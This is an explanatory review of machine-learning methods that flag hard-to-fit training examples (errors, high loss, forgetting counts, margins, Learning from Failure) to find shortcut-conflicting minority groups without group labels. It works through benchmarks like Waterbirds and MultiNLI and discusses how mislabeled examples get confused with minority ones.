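# Using training errors, high loss and forgetting to find minority-group examples without group labels

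## Why examples that are hard to fit are taken for minority examples

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, or online comments into toxic and non-toxic ones. It learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label. Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss over all the training examples is small. The loss on an example is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label.

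A model can have a small average loss and still fail on a whole kind of example. This happens when the training data contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in most examples but is not part of the task. Most photographs of ducks include water, so a model can classify most ducks correctly by detecting water, but it will then misclassify a duck in the woods. The bird itself, which defines the label, is the core feature. An example is shortcut-aligned if the shortcut predicts its true label (water behind a duck) and shortcut-conflicting if the shortcut predicts the wrong one (trees behind a duck).

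Researchers measure the damage a shortcut does by worst-group accuracy, which is test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value, and a minority group is a group of shortcut-conflicting examples that is rare in the training data. With group labels, which record each training example's group, researchers can rebalance the training directly. But annotating every example is expensive and requires knowing the shortcut first. Many methods therefore train a first model, called the identification model, flag the training examples it fits badly, and give those examples more weight when training a second model. These methods infer that examples that are hard to fit belong to a minority group, but examples can be hard to fit for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

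### Waterbirds and the other benchmarks

Much of this work uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl received the label waterbird, and every other species the label landbird. Oceans and lakes served as water backgrounds, bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set 95% of the birds in each class sit on the matching background. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, lists the sizes of the four training groups, which add up to 4,795 images:

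| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Later worst-group results for standard training vary widely. Kumar reports 57.3%. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues reached 85.5% in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), after trying 50 combinations of settings and keeping the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. A method's gain over standard training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly the standard model was tuned.

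CelebA, one of four other benchmarks that recur, consists of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. Idrissi and colleagues count 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The shortcut is a negation word, such as "never", in the second sentence. Among the 206,175 training pairs, such a word appears in 11,158 contradictions, but in only 1,992 neutral pairs and 1,521 entailments.

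The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. Of the comments that mention one, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. The coarse version of the dataset has four groups. The largest contains 148,186 non-toxic comments that don't mention an identity, and the smallest contains 12,731 toxic comments that don't mention one. A finer version has 16 overlapping groups, two for each of eight identities.

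Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colour added, has two versions that are easy to confuse. The version in *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) has ten digits whose colour matches the digit in 95% to 99.5% of training images. The version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) has two classes and two colours, and its labels are deliberately flipped with probability 0.25, so colour predicts the label better than the digit does.

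The usual comparison method, also from Sagawa and colleagues, is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It needs a group label for every training example. Standard training minimises the average loss over examples; group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of [ (1/n(g)) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the n(g) examples in g ]

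In 2019, group DRO with tuned regularisation reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, while standard training under the same search reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4%. The regularisation matters because once a model fits every training example, there is no worst group left to improve. On CelebA, group DRO and standard training both got 41.1% when trained to convergence.

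Group DRO is only a rough upper bound for methods without group labels, though many papers treat it as one. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 87.1% for group DRO and 89.1% for discarding images until the four groups were the same size. This difference is within the variation between runs.

### What happens when the shortcut comes first

A rule that reads only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (the aligned images) and wrong on the other 240 (the conflicting images). If the background is also easier to learn than the bird, nearly every early update moves the parameters towards that rule and makes the model more confidently wrong on the 240. The conflicting images begin to drive the training only as the loss on the aligned images approaches zero and their contribution to the updates shrinks. Nam and colleagues observed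 this sequence in 2020, when the loss on conflicting examples first rose and began to fall only after the loss on aligned examples had come close to zero. Difficulty identifies conflicting examples only where the shortcut is easier to learn than the label, as they showed by swapping the two on Colored MNIST. With the digit as label and colour as shortcut, a model trained on 99% aligned data scored 50.3% on a balanced test set, against 96.4% for a model trained without the correlation. With colour as label and the digit as shortcut, accuracy stayed at 99.97%, and the two kinds of example had almost indistinguishable losses.

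The difference in fit between groups nearly disappears if training continues for long enough. After one pass through the Waterbirds training set, Sagawa and colleagues' standard model had a training accuracy of 86.2% on average and 7.1% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 91.3% and 14.2%. At convergence, worst-group training accuracy was at least 99.9% on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, because a network of this size can memorise the examples that the shortcut doesn't fit. Using training errors to flag minority examples therefore requires stopping early or limiting how closely the model fits the data in some other way. For example, a strong penalty on large weights kept worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds at 35.7% while the average reached 97.6%.

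### Four ways to measure difficulty

The simplest flag is a mistake. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, stop the identification model f after T steps of training and collect its error set, the training examples that it misclassifies:

E = { (xᵢ, yᵢ) : f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ }

Per-example loss gives a graded version of the same thing. For the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the given label:

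ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Both describe the model at one moment. Another option is to follow an example through training and count how often the model loses it again. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a change from a correct to an incorrect prediction between consecutive updates. If aₜ is 1 when the prediction at step t is correct and 0 when it is not, the count for an example is

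number of forgetting events = number of steps t with aₜ = 1 and aₜ₊₁ = 0

In practice, an example is checked only when it comes up in a training batch, so the count of forgetting events is a lower bound. An example that the model never gets right has no forgetting events, so such examples are put at the top of the ranking by hand.

The margin is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average it over the T epochs (passes through the data) of training. With zₜ(c) for the score of class c at epoch t:

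Mₜ = zₜ(y) − max { zₜ(c) : c ≠ y }

AUM = (1/T) · (M₁ + M₂ + … + M at epoch T)

These measures are closely related. An example is misclassified exactly when its margin is negative. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin, ℓ = log(1 + e⁻ᴹ), so an example is misclassified exactly when its loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Forgetting counts are less tightly related to the margin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.74 between the number of times the model forgot an example and its average margin on those occasions.

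Each of these quantities compares the prediction with the given label, so none can distinguish a mismatch caused by an odd input from one caused by a wrong label. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10 and found that the most forgotten examples were the mislabeled ones. Every mislabeled example that the model learned was forgotten at least once.

### Four reasons why an example may be hard to fit

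Group-robustness methods look for examples that are hard to fit because they conflict with the shortcut. A mallard in a bamboo forest, for instance, is correctly labeled waterbird, but the background suggests a landbird.

An example may also be mislabeled, as some are in Waterbirds. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in the dataset are labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and provides a corrected version. The error seems to have spread to other papers. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee in its list of seabirds, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, still put the same three under "water" in a new test set made from the same photographs. All three birds live in woods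 and grassland, but their names contain the letters "tern", and the tern is on Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds, so a careless text search probably caused the error.

Some examples are ambiguous, meaning that careful people would disagree about the label. The Waterbirds rule makes a kingfisher a landbird because it appears on neither the seabird list nor the waterfowl list, but a reasonable annotator could object, since kingfishers live on fish and nest in river banks. Backgrounds can be ambiguous too. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, a 2022 paper on inferring groups from image style, shows Waterbirds images whose official background is water although vegetation or sand dominates the scene. A gull on such a background is recorded as shortcut-aligned, but a model that relies on backgrounds may well treat it as conflicting.

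An intrinsically hard example has a correct label but a core feature that is difficult to learn, whether or not the shortcut predicts the label. The bird may be a cormorant with its head tucked away, for example, or belong to a species with only a few photographs. While the model relies on the background, water behind the cormorant may hide the difficulty. The difficulty appears when the background is a weak clue to the label, or once the model has begun to use the bird.

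Conflict and mislabeling interact in a way that is easiest to see with a model that looks at nothing but the background:

| Bird | Background | Given label | Prediction from the background | Fits the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | Landbird | Landbird | Yes |
| Waterbird | Land | Waterbird | Landbird | No |
| Landbird | Land | Waterbird (wrong) | Landbird | No |
| Landbird | Water | Waterbird (wrong) | Waterbird | Yes |

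The true waterbird in the forest and the mislabeled landbird in the forest have the same background and the same label, and hence the same loss. The mislabeled landbird on water has a low loss. Most of the meadowlarks are probably in this second group, because Sagawa and colleagues chose backgrounds according to the label, so a meadowlark already labeled as a waterbird had a 95% chance of being placed on water. Early training errors would miss most of these birds and identify the few on land.

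Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, cross-classify examples in a similar way, using camels, deserts and forests, and count every case as difficult except the correctly labelled, aligned one. That is fair with ten classes, because a random wrong label on a conflicting example agrees with the shortcut only one time in nine. With two classes, the wrong label always agrees with the shortcut, so a mislabelled conflicting example should be easy to fit.

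Experiments on mislabeling mostly rely on artificial errors, usually symmetric label noise, which spreads wrong labels evenly over the classes. Ahn and Yun's formula replaces a label, with some probability p, by a draw from all C classes, the correct one included. The label noise rate η, the share of examples whose given label is actually wrong, is then smaller than p:

η = p · (C − 1) / C

When each label has a probability p of being replaced by a class drawn uniformly at random, the draw sometimes returns the original class, so a p of 10% makes 9% of the labels wrong with ten classes and 5% with two. Real mistakes are not necessarily random. The meadowlark error, for example, moves whole species from one class to the other.

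### Opposite advice for the same examples

Networks fit some examples late, and two research communities draw opposite conclusions from this. Researchers in group robustness emphasise high-loss examples because they believe these examples conflict with the shortcut, while researchers in label noise reduce their influence or discard them because they believe the labels are wrong. Nam and colleagues, who work on robustness, noted that their loss curves resembled earlier findings on randomly labelled data. Pleiss and colleagues, who work on label noise, delete examples whose averaged margin is too low. They cut test error by 1.2 percentage points by removing 13% of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10.

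Both camps can report success partly because they measure it differently. Pleiss and colleagues measured average test error, which would hardly change if a small group were lost. They recognised the danger of discarding rare but useful examples, such as a dog of an uncommon breed, and designed their threshold to keep them. But in their CIFAR-100 test with 40% label noise, up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples had a negative averaged margin.

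In 2022, Ahn and Yun tested several label-noise filters, including one by Pleiss and colleagues, on data with both a shortcut and about 5,000 mislabeled examples. The filters removed nearly all the mislabeled examples, but they also removed correctly labeled examples that conflicted with the shortcut, the ones a robustness method needs most. Neither removing hard-to-fit examples nor giving them more weight is safe without some way to tell whether they are mislabeled or conflict with the shortcut. A separate line of work tries to make that distinction.

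### Measuring what a flagged set contains

When group labels are available for checking, three numbers measure how well a flagged set captures a target group. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are in the group. Recall is the share of the group that is flagged. Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the data, so random flagging would give an enrichment of 1.

Precision and recall together determine how much of the dataset a method flags, even where a paper leaves that figure out. Take a dataset of N examples, a group of G, a flagged set of F, and B examples that are in both. Recall is B/G and precision is B/F, so B equals recall × G and also equals precision × F. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives

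flagged share of the data = recall × group share ÷ precision

Kumar's results can be used to check the identity. Kumar flags the 462 images whose predicted class changes under blurring, and 169 of them belong to the two minority groups. Recall is 169/240, or 70.4%; precision is 169/462, or 36.6%; and the group share is 240/4,795, or 5.0%. From these values, the identity gives a flagged share of 9.6%, which matches 462/4,795.

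Precision depends heavily on which minority groups count as the target. If only the 56 waterbirds on land count, the same flagged set contains 39 of them and its precision drops to 8.4%, although recall barely changes. Enrichment is also nearly the same, at 7.3 for both minority groups together and 7.2 for the waterbirds on land, and is better for comparing groups of different sizes.

Precision cannot exceed the group's share of the training set divided by the share flagged, because recall cannot exceed 1. This bound is low for error sets collected early in training. Sagawa and colleagues' one-epoch model misclassified 13.8% of the Waterbirds training images, or about 660. Even if these included all 240 minority images, precision would be 36%, and more than 400 of the errors would come from the majority groups. Class imbalance may account for many of those errors. Waterbirds make up only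 23% of the training set, so a model that has learned little will tend to predict "landbird" and misclassify even waterbirds on water.

Kumar considers false alarms a minor problem because extra weight on a majority image does little harm. That is plausible for a correctly labeled gull on a lake. But a meadowlark mislabeled as a waterbird counts as the same kind of false alarm in the precision figure, and giving it extra weight trains the model toward the wrong label.

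## Forgotten examples in language inference data

Toneva and colleagues introduced forgetting counts in image classification in 2018 to find out which training images a network could do without, not to study shortcuts. For each image, they counted how many times the network's prediction changed from correct to incorrect between one appearance in a training batch and the next.

In each of five runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 31.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 stayed correctly classified once the network had learned them. Forgetting counts from different runs had an average correlation of 0.89, so they mostly reflect the images rather than chance. The unforgettable CIFAR-10 images show their class plainly, such as a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten ones have uncommon features, such as a truck on a brown background. That truck could well be a shortcut-conflicting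 example, but CIFAR-10 has no group labels to check this against. In CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten images were instead forgotten because each appears in the training set under more than one label. One picture, for example, is labeled both girl and baby, and each update on one copy pushes the network to forget the other.

Forgetting is only loosely related to learning late. The rank correlation between when the network first classified an image correctly and how many times it later forgot that image was 0.56, and the network learned many forgettable images within three or four presentations. Early mistakes and forgotten examples will therefore only partly overlap.

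Toneva and colleagues could delete the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events and lose almost no test accuracy. When they removed 5,000 images at a time, the damage grew with the forgetting count for most of the range. It shrank again for the most forgotten images, some of which seemed to make the network worse. They suspected that these were outliers or had wrong labels, but left open how to separate them from the informative images. A later method called second-split forgetting addresses this problem.

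### Tracking a weak model

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used forgetting to look for minority examples in text without knowing the shortcut. They worked with three datasets of text pairs. The full MultiNLI training set has 392,703 pairs. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has 384,348 pairs of questions, and the model has to decide whether the two questions are paraphrases. FEVER has 242,911 training examples, and the model has to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Word overlap is a shortcut in all three datasets, since texts that share many words tend to be entailments, paraphrases or supported claims. Negation words are also a shortcut, at least in MultiNLI and FEVER.

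They call an example forgettable if the model forgets it at least once or never gets it right. They trained the identification model for five epochs and recorded its predictions after each, so an example could have at most two forgetting events. This makes the measure much coarser than the one for images, and the forgettable set is close to the set of examples the model misclassifies at the end of training. All of those errors are forgettable, because the model either never learned them or forgot them. The forgettable set also includes examples that the model forgot and then relearned, but not those it learned late and kept.

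The researchers wanted to improve BERT, a language model that is first trained on a large amount of general text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task. But they mostly tracked forgetting in two far weaker networks. The first, a bag-of-words model, pools the word vectors of each text, ignoring word order, and a small network compares the two results. It can detect that two sentences share words, but it can't distinguish "The president advised the doctor" from "The doctor advised the president". The second, a BiLSTM, reads the words in order but also encodes the two texts separately.

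| Training set | Forgettable for bag of words | Forgettable for BiLSTM | Forgettable for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63,390 (16.1%) | 46,740 (11.9%) | 17,748 (4.5%) |
| QQP | 71,116 (18.5%) | 76,634 (19.9%) | 20,498 (5.3%) |
| FEVER | 76,368 (31.4%) | 68,406 (28.2%) | 21,066 (8.7%) |

A weak model takes little compute to train, and it forgets more examples, which gives a larger and more varied set. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also expected small networks to memorise less, so that their failures would represent the minority better, but the bag-of-words model still memorised a good deal. It classified 64.0% of new MultiNLI pairs correctly, but it must have classified at least 84% of the training pairs correctly by the end of training, because the forgettable set contains all of its final training errors.

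### What the averages show about the flagged sets

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues checked whether the forgettable sets were rich in minority examples by comparing their average properties with those of the whole training set. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. In the table below, the positive label is entailment, paraphrase or "supports", and the negative label is contradiction, non-paraphrase or "refutes". Each cell gives the figure for the whole training set, followed by the figure for the bag-of-words forgettables.

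| Training set | Mean overlap, positive label | Mean overlap, other labels | Contains a negation word, negative label | Contains a negation word, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.30 | 31.5% → 9.9% | 10.4% → 11.5% |
| QQP | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.34 → 0.49 | 6.2% → 4.1% | 4.0% → 4.6% |
| FEVER | 0.19 → 0.18 | 0.15 → 0.17 | 16.4% → 1.6% | 1.2% → 3.1% |

Among the forgettable examples, the usual relation between overlap and label is reversed on MultiNLI and nearly disappears on the other two datasets. The link between negation and the negative label also disappears. The forgettable sets therefore differ from random samples in the expected direction. But these results are averages, and the paper does not report the precision or recall of a flagged set for any minority group. Later work on MultiNLI error sets partly fills this gap.

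The negation columns allow a rough estimate for one group. A MultiNLI pair that contains a negation word but is not a contradiction conflicts with the shortcut. Such pairs make up 10.4% of all non-contradictions and 11.5% of the forgettable ones, a ratio of only 1.1, compared with 2.6 on FEVER. The forgettable set differs from the full MultiNLI data mostly in its contradictions, because those with a negation word are largely absent from the forgettable set. Contradictions without a negation word remain, but they are more than two-thirds of all contradictions and hardly a minority, so the flag is better at excluding easy examples than at finding rare ones.

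Wrong labels could also produce the reversal in overlap. Suppose someone picked MultiNLI pairs at random and gave each a random wrong label. The pairs labeled entailment would have an average overlap of 0.22, because none of them is really an entailment. If the three labels are equally common, the other pairs would have a higher average, about 0.28, because half of them really are entailments.

### Fine-tuning a second time

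Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the full training set for three epochs, then on only the forgettable examples for three more, with a learning rate four or five times smaller. They tested the MultiNLI models on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, all with high word overlap. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that relies on overlap alone scores 50%.

| Training of BERT | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
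|---|---|---|
| Full training set only | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Then bag-of-words forgettables | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Then BiLSTM forgettables | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Then BERT's own forgettables | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Then 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |

The random-subset control rules out extra training as the cause of the gain. Set size doesn't explain the weak model's advantage, because the bag-of-words set still gave significantly better results when the researchers cut it to the size of BERT's.

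The test set for QQP was PAWS, 677 question pairs made largely by scrambling words. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing, while accuracy on QQP itself fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. FEVER was the only dataset where ordinary accuracy did not fall. It rose from 86.1% to 87.1%, and accuracy on a test set built to defeat models that ignore the evidence rose from 57.7% to 61.0%. Larger models started with higher accuracy and also improved. XLNet-large, another pretrained language model, rose from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS.

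Some of the HANS gain is probably recalibration rather than less use of the shortcut. The paper's appendix splits the MultiNLI results by overlap. After the second fine-tuning on bag-of-words forgettables, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.1% on high-overlap entailments and rose from 85.5% to 86.9% on high-overlap pairs that aren't entailments, as expected if the model uses the shortcut less. But using it less should also help on low-overlap entailments, which conflict with the shortcut, and accuracy there fell from 76.0% to 73.4%. Accuracy also fell on low-overlap paraphrases in QQP. At least part of the change seems to come from the model predicting entailment less often overall. A further analysis by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues is consistent with this. Ordinary BERT could already tell HANS entailments from the rest if the probability required for "entailment" was set very high, and the second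 fine-tuning moved the best threshold to 0.5.

The bag-of-words forgettables did not improve results on three other robustness tests. One of these, a hard subset of MultiNLI, contains pairs whose label a model can't easily guess from the second sentence alone. The researchers then identified forgettables with a model that reads only the second sentence, and using these raised accuracy on the hard subset from 76.5% to 78.0%. The method needs no group labels, but the choice of weak model determines which shortcut it addresses, and the researchers had to know about the second-sentence shortcut in advance to address it.

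### Noisy labels and training on forgettables alone

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues say that noisy annotations in QQP could explain part of the accuracy lost on it. They didn't test this or inspect the flagged pairs. It is plausible, though, because a low rate of label noise across the dataset can become substantial in a flagged set. If 3% of QQP labels were wrong and all of those pairs were forgettable, they would make up 16% of the bag-of-words set, and BERT would spend its last three epochs training on that set.

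The problem with forgettable examples was clearest when BERT was fine-tuned on them alone, without the first stage. With the 17,748 examples that BERT itself had forgotten, MultiNLI accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 74.7% for a random subset of the same size. (The paper's text gives the MultiNLI accuracy as 37.9%, but its table lists that as the HANS figure.) The set forgotten by the bag-of-words model did less badly on MultiNLI, at 68.2% compared with 79.9% for a random subset. On HANS it did slightly better than the random subset, at 55.4% compared with 51.8%.

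The HANS score of 37.9% is well below the roughly 50% that a model would get if it had learned nothing. The model learned a relation from BERT's forgettable set that is systematically wrong for HANS. The researchers attribute the poor results to the intrinsic difficulty of these examples, but wrong labels could also explain them, as could a set so one-sided that the model learns the shortcut in reverse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

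They present this as a contrast with the image results, but the two experiments aren't really comparable, because Toneva and colleagues kept about 70% of CIFAR-10, while the text subsets hold between 4.5% and 16% of MultiNLI. Recent work on larger models suggests a more general reason why training on small, difficult subsets works badly. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the hardest examples of three question-answering datasets, using five difficulty scores (none based on forgetting counts). Random subsets were often as good or better. Accuracy was lower when a subset's mix of topics and forms was further from that of the full data, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Fine-tuning on the full data first and then on the subset avoids most of this problem, because the model has already seen every example.

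### Stronger language models

In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) re-implemented the forgetting method using the examples that each model had itself forgotten from SNLI, an older inference dataset. Accuracy on HANS rose from 57.7% to 61.5% for BERT but only from 74.3% to 74.7% for the stronger RoBERTa-large, which had forgotten a third fewer examples.

Since 2025, researchers have tried related ideas on large language models, though none of these studies counts forgetting events. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues also used a weak model to identify examples. They tracked the losses of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on mathematics problems for a third of an epoch, flagged the 38% it learned slowly, and duplicated these in the training data of models with up to 2.7 billion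 parameters. Accuracy improved by up to 18% in relative terms, while duplicating random problems made little difference. Flags from the 2.7-billion-parameter model itself worked about as well as those from Pythia-70M. These data have no known shortcut, so the result supports giving slowly learned examples more weight but doesn't show that they are a minority group. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) targets shortcuts in language tasks without group labels, but it mixes the internal representations of minority examples into those of majority examples with the same label instead of giving the minority more weight.

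*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing flagged errors in a large language model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs, ran it on 10,000 new ones, and swapped up to 500 misclassified pairs per label into the training set. Average accuracy on six harder test sets was 59.4%, compared with 59.6% without the swap. One of the researchers read 50 of the added pairs and disagreed with the given label in 54% of them, compared with 4% in the original training data. When the added pairs were instead ones the model was uncertain about, the disagreement rate was 24% and accuracy rose to 61.1%. With 20 runs instead of five, this gain was smaller but statistically significant.

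The 54% is close to what simple arithmetic gives. The fine-tuned model misclassifies 7.5% of SNLI test pairs. If 4% of pairs have wrong labels and the model predicts a different label for nearly all of them, they account for about 4/7.5, or 53%, of its errors. The 4% rests on two pairs out of 50, so the close match is partly luck. But in general, as a model improves, its correctable mistakes disappear and the wrong labels make up a larger share of its errors. For a model as weak as the bag of words, which misclassifies 36% of new pairs, the same wrong labels would account for only about 11% of errors. This is another reason to track a weak model, though Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues did not give it.

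## Weighting by relative loss: Learning from Failure

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for minority examples with a network much weaker than the one they wanted to improve. In 2020, Nam and colleagues instead used two networks of the same size and changed the loss function of one to make it rely on the shortcut. Their method, Learning from Failure, gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1, rather than flagging some examples and not others, and the weight changes during training.

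The two networks train side by side. The biased model plays the part of the identification model, and the debiased model is the one to be used afterwards. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Update the biased model with a loss called generalized cross-entropy.
3. Compute a weight for each example from the losses of both models.
4. Update the debiased model with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by the weights.

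### Why generalized cross-entropy strengthens the shortcut

Let p be the probability that a model assigns to the given label. Generalized cross-entropy is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The two losses differ in how strongly a badly fitted example affects the parameters, which the gradients show:

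gradient of cross-entropy = −(1/p) · ∇p

gradient of GCE = −p^(q−1) · ∇p = p^q · (gradient of cross-entropy)

Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7. The factor p^q is then 0.99 for an example with p = 0.99, 0.62 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.01.

Perfectly fitted examples don't dominate the training, since they have almost no gradient under either loss. Under cross-entropy, an example's gradient on the score of its given label has size 1 − p, so the gradient at p = 0.01 is about twice as large as at p = 0.5. Under generalized cross-entropy the size is p^q · (1 − p), and the badly fitted example's gradient is only about an eighth as large as the half-learned one's. On Colored MNIST, colour soon raises p for the aligned digits. This gives them more influence and the conflicting digits less, so the model relies on colour even more.

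Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, designed the loss to reduce the influence of mislabeled examples on a classifier's training. They kept q below 1 because training with q = 1 is very slow. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with q = 1 never exceeded 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. In Learning from Failure, the same property makes the biased model ignore conflicting examples. But it also ignores mislabeled examples, so both kinds keep a high loss.

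### The weight of a mislabeled digit

Writing ℓ_B for the biased model's cross-entropy loss on an example and ℓ_D for the debiased model's, the weight is

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D)

Suppose most zeros in the training set are red and most sevens are green. The probabilities below are invented but plausible for an early stage of training, when the debiased model still relies on colour too.

| Image | Given label | Biased model: p (loss) | Debiased model: p (loss) | Weight |
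|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.04 |
| Green zero | 0 | 0.01 (4.61) | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.67 |
| Red zero | 7 (wrong) | 0.01 (4.61) | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.67 |

The method is meant to find the green zero, but it gives the mislabeled red zero the same weight because the formula uses only the probabilities of the given labels.

The weights can separate later. Once the debiased model recognises shapes, it might give the green zero's label a probability of 0.90 and the mislabeled digit's wrong label a probability of 0.01. Their weights would then be 0.98 and 0.50. Even so, the mislabeled digit would affect the update more, because each weight multiplies a gradient and the mislabeled digit's gradient is much larger. Its weighted gradient is 0.50 × 0.99, or about 0.50, compared with 0.98 × 0.10, or about 0.10, for the green zero. If the debiased model starts to memorise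 the wrong label, the mislabeled digit's weight rises towards 1 as well.

In practice, Nam and colleagues used a running average of each loss and also divided it by the largest loss in the class, as Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues point out in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (2023). Neither step takes into account whether a label is correct. In 2022, Ahn and Yun plotted the weights at the end of training and found that the weights of mislabeled aligned examples overlapped with those of correctly labeled conflicting examples.

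### Results on clean labels

Nam and colleagues tested on images in which every combination of digit and colour was equally common. Learning from Failure beat standard training at every level of conflict, and also group DRO, which had the group labels:

| Conflicting share of Colored MNIST training set | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
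| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

The gain depends on training the biased model with generalized cross-entropy. When Learning from Failure used ordinary cross-entropy instead, its accuracy at 1% conflict was 49.9%, no better than standard training. A biased model trained this way learns some digit shapes along with the colours and gets about half of the conflicting test images right, so its loss doesn't reliably identify the conflicting examples. With generalized cross-entropy, the biased model's accuracy on those images was close to random guessing.

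Later results are less favourable where the shortcut is weaker. Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who generated Colored MNIST afresh for each run, found that Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.9% when 1% of training examples conflicted with the shortcut. It did worse than standard training at 5% conflict (81.2% against 85.5%) and far worse at 20% (70.2% against 94.9%). In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) found it 6 to 11 percentage points below standard training on all four tasks they built from UTKFace, a set of face photographs. According to *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024), the method relies on a shortcut that is present in most training examples. Someone without group labels can't easily check how common the shortcut is, which is a problem for a method meant for unknown shortcuts.

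### Filtering the biased model's training data

The biased model still trains on the conflicting examples, and generalized cross-entropy only reduces their influence. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that the remaining influence matters even when only 1% of the examples conflict. They compared the usual biased model with one trained directly on shortcut labels. The usual model classified more images correctly on a test set without the correlation, so it had learned part of the real task. It also led to lower weights for the conflicting examples.

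The researchers also removed conflicting examples from the biased model's training set by hand, this time training that model with ordinary cross-entropy. The debiased model's accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 58.5% with all the conflicting examples present to 81.6% with only a fifth of them left. Accuracy fell back to 63.2% when the researchers also cut the aligned examples to a fifth, so the biased model needs plenty of those too.

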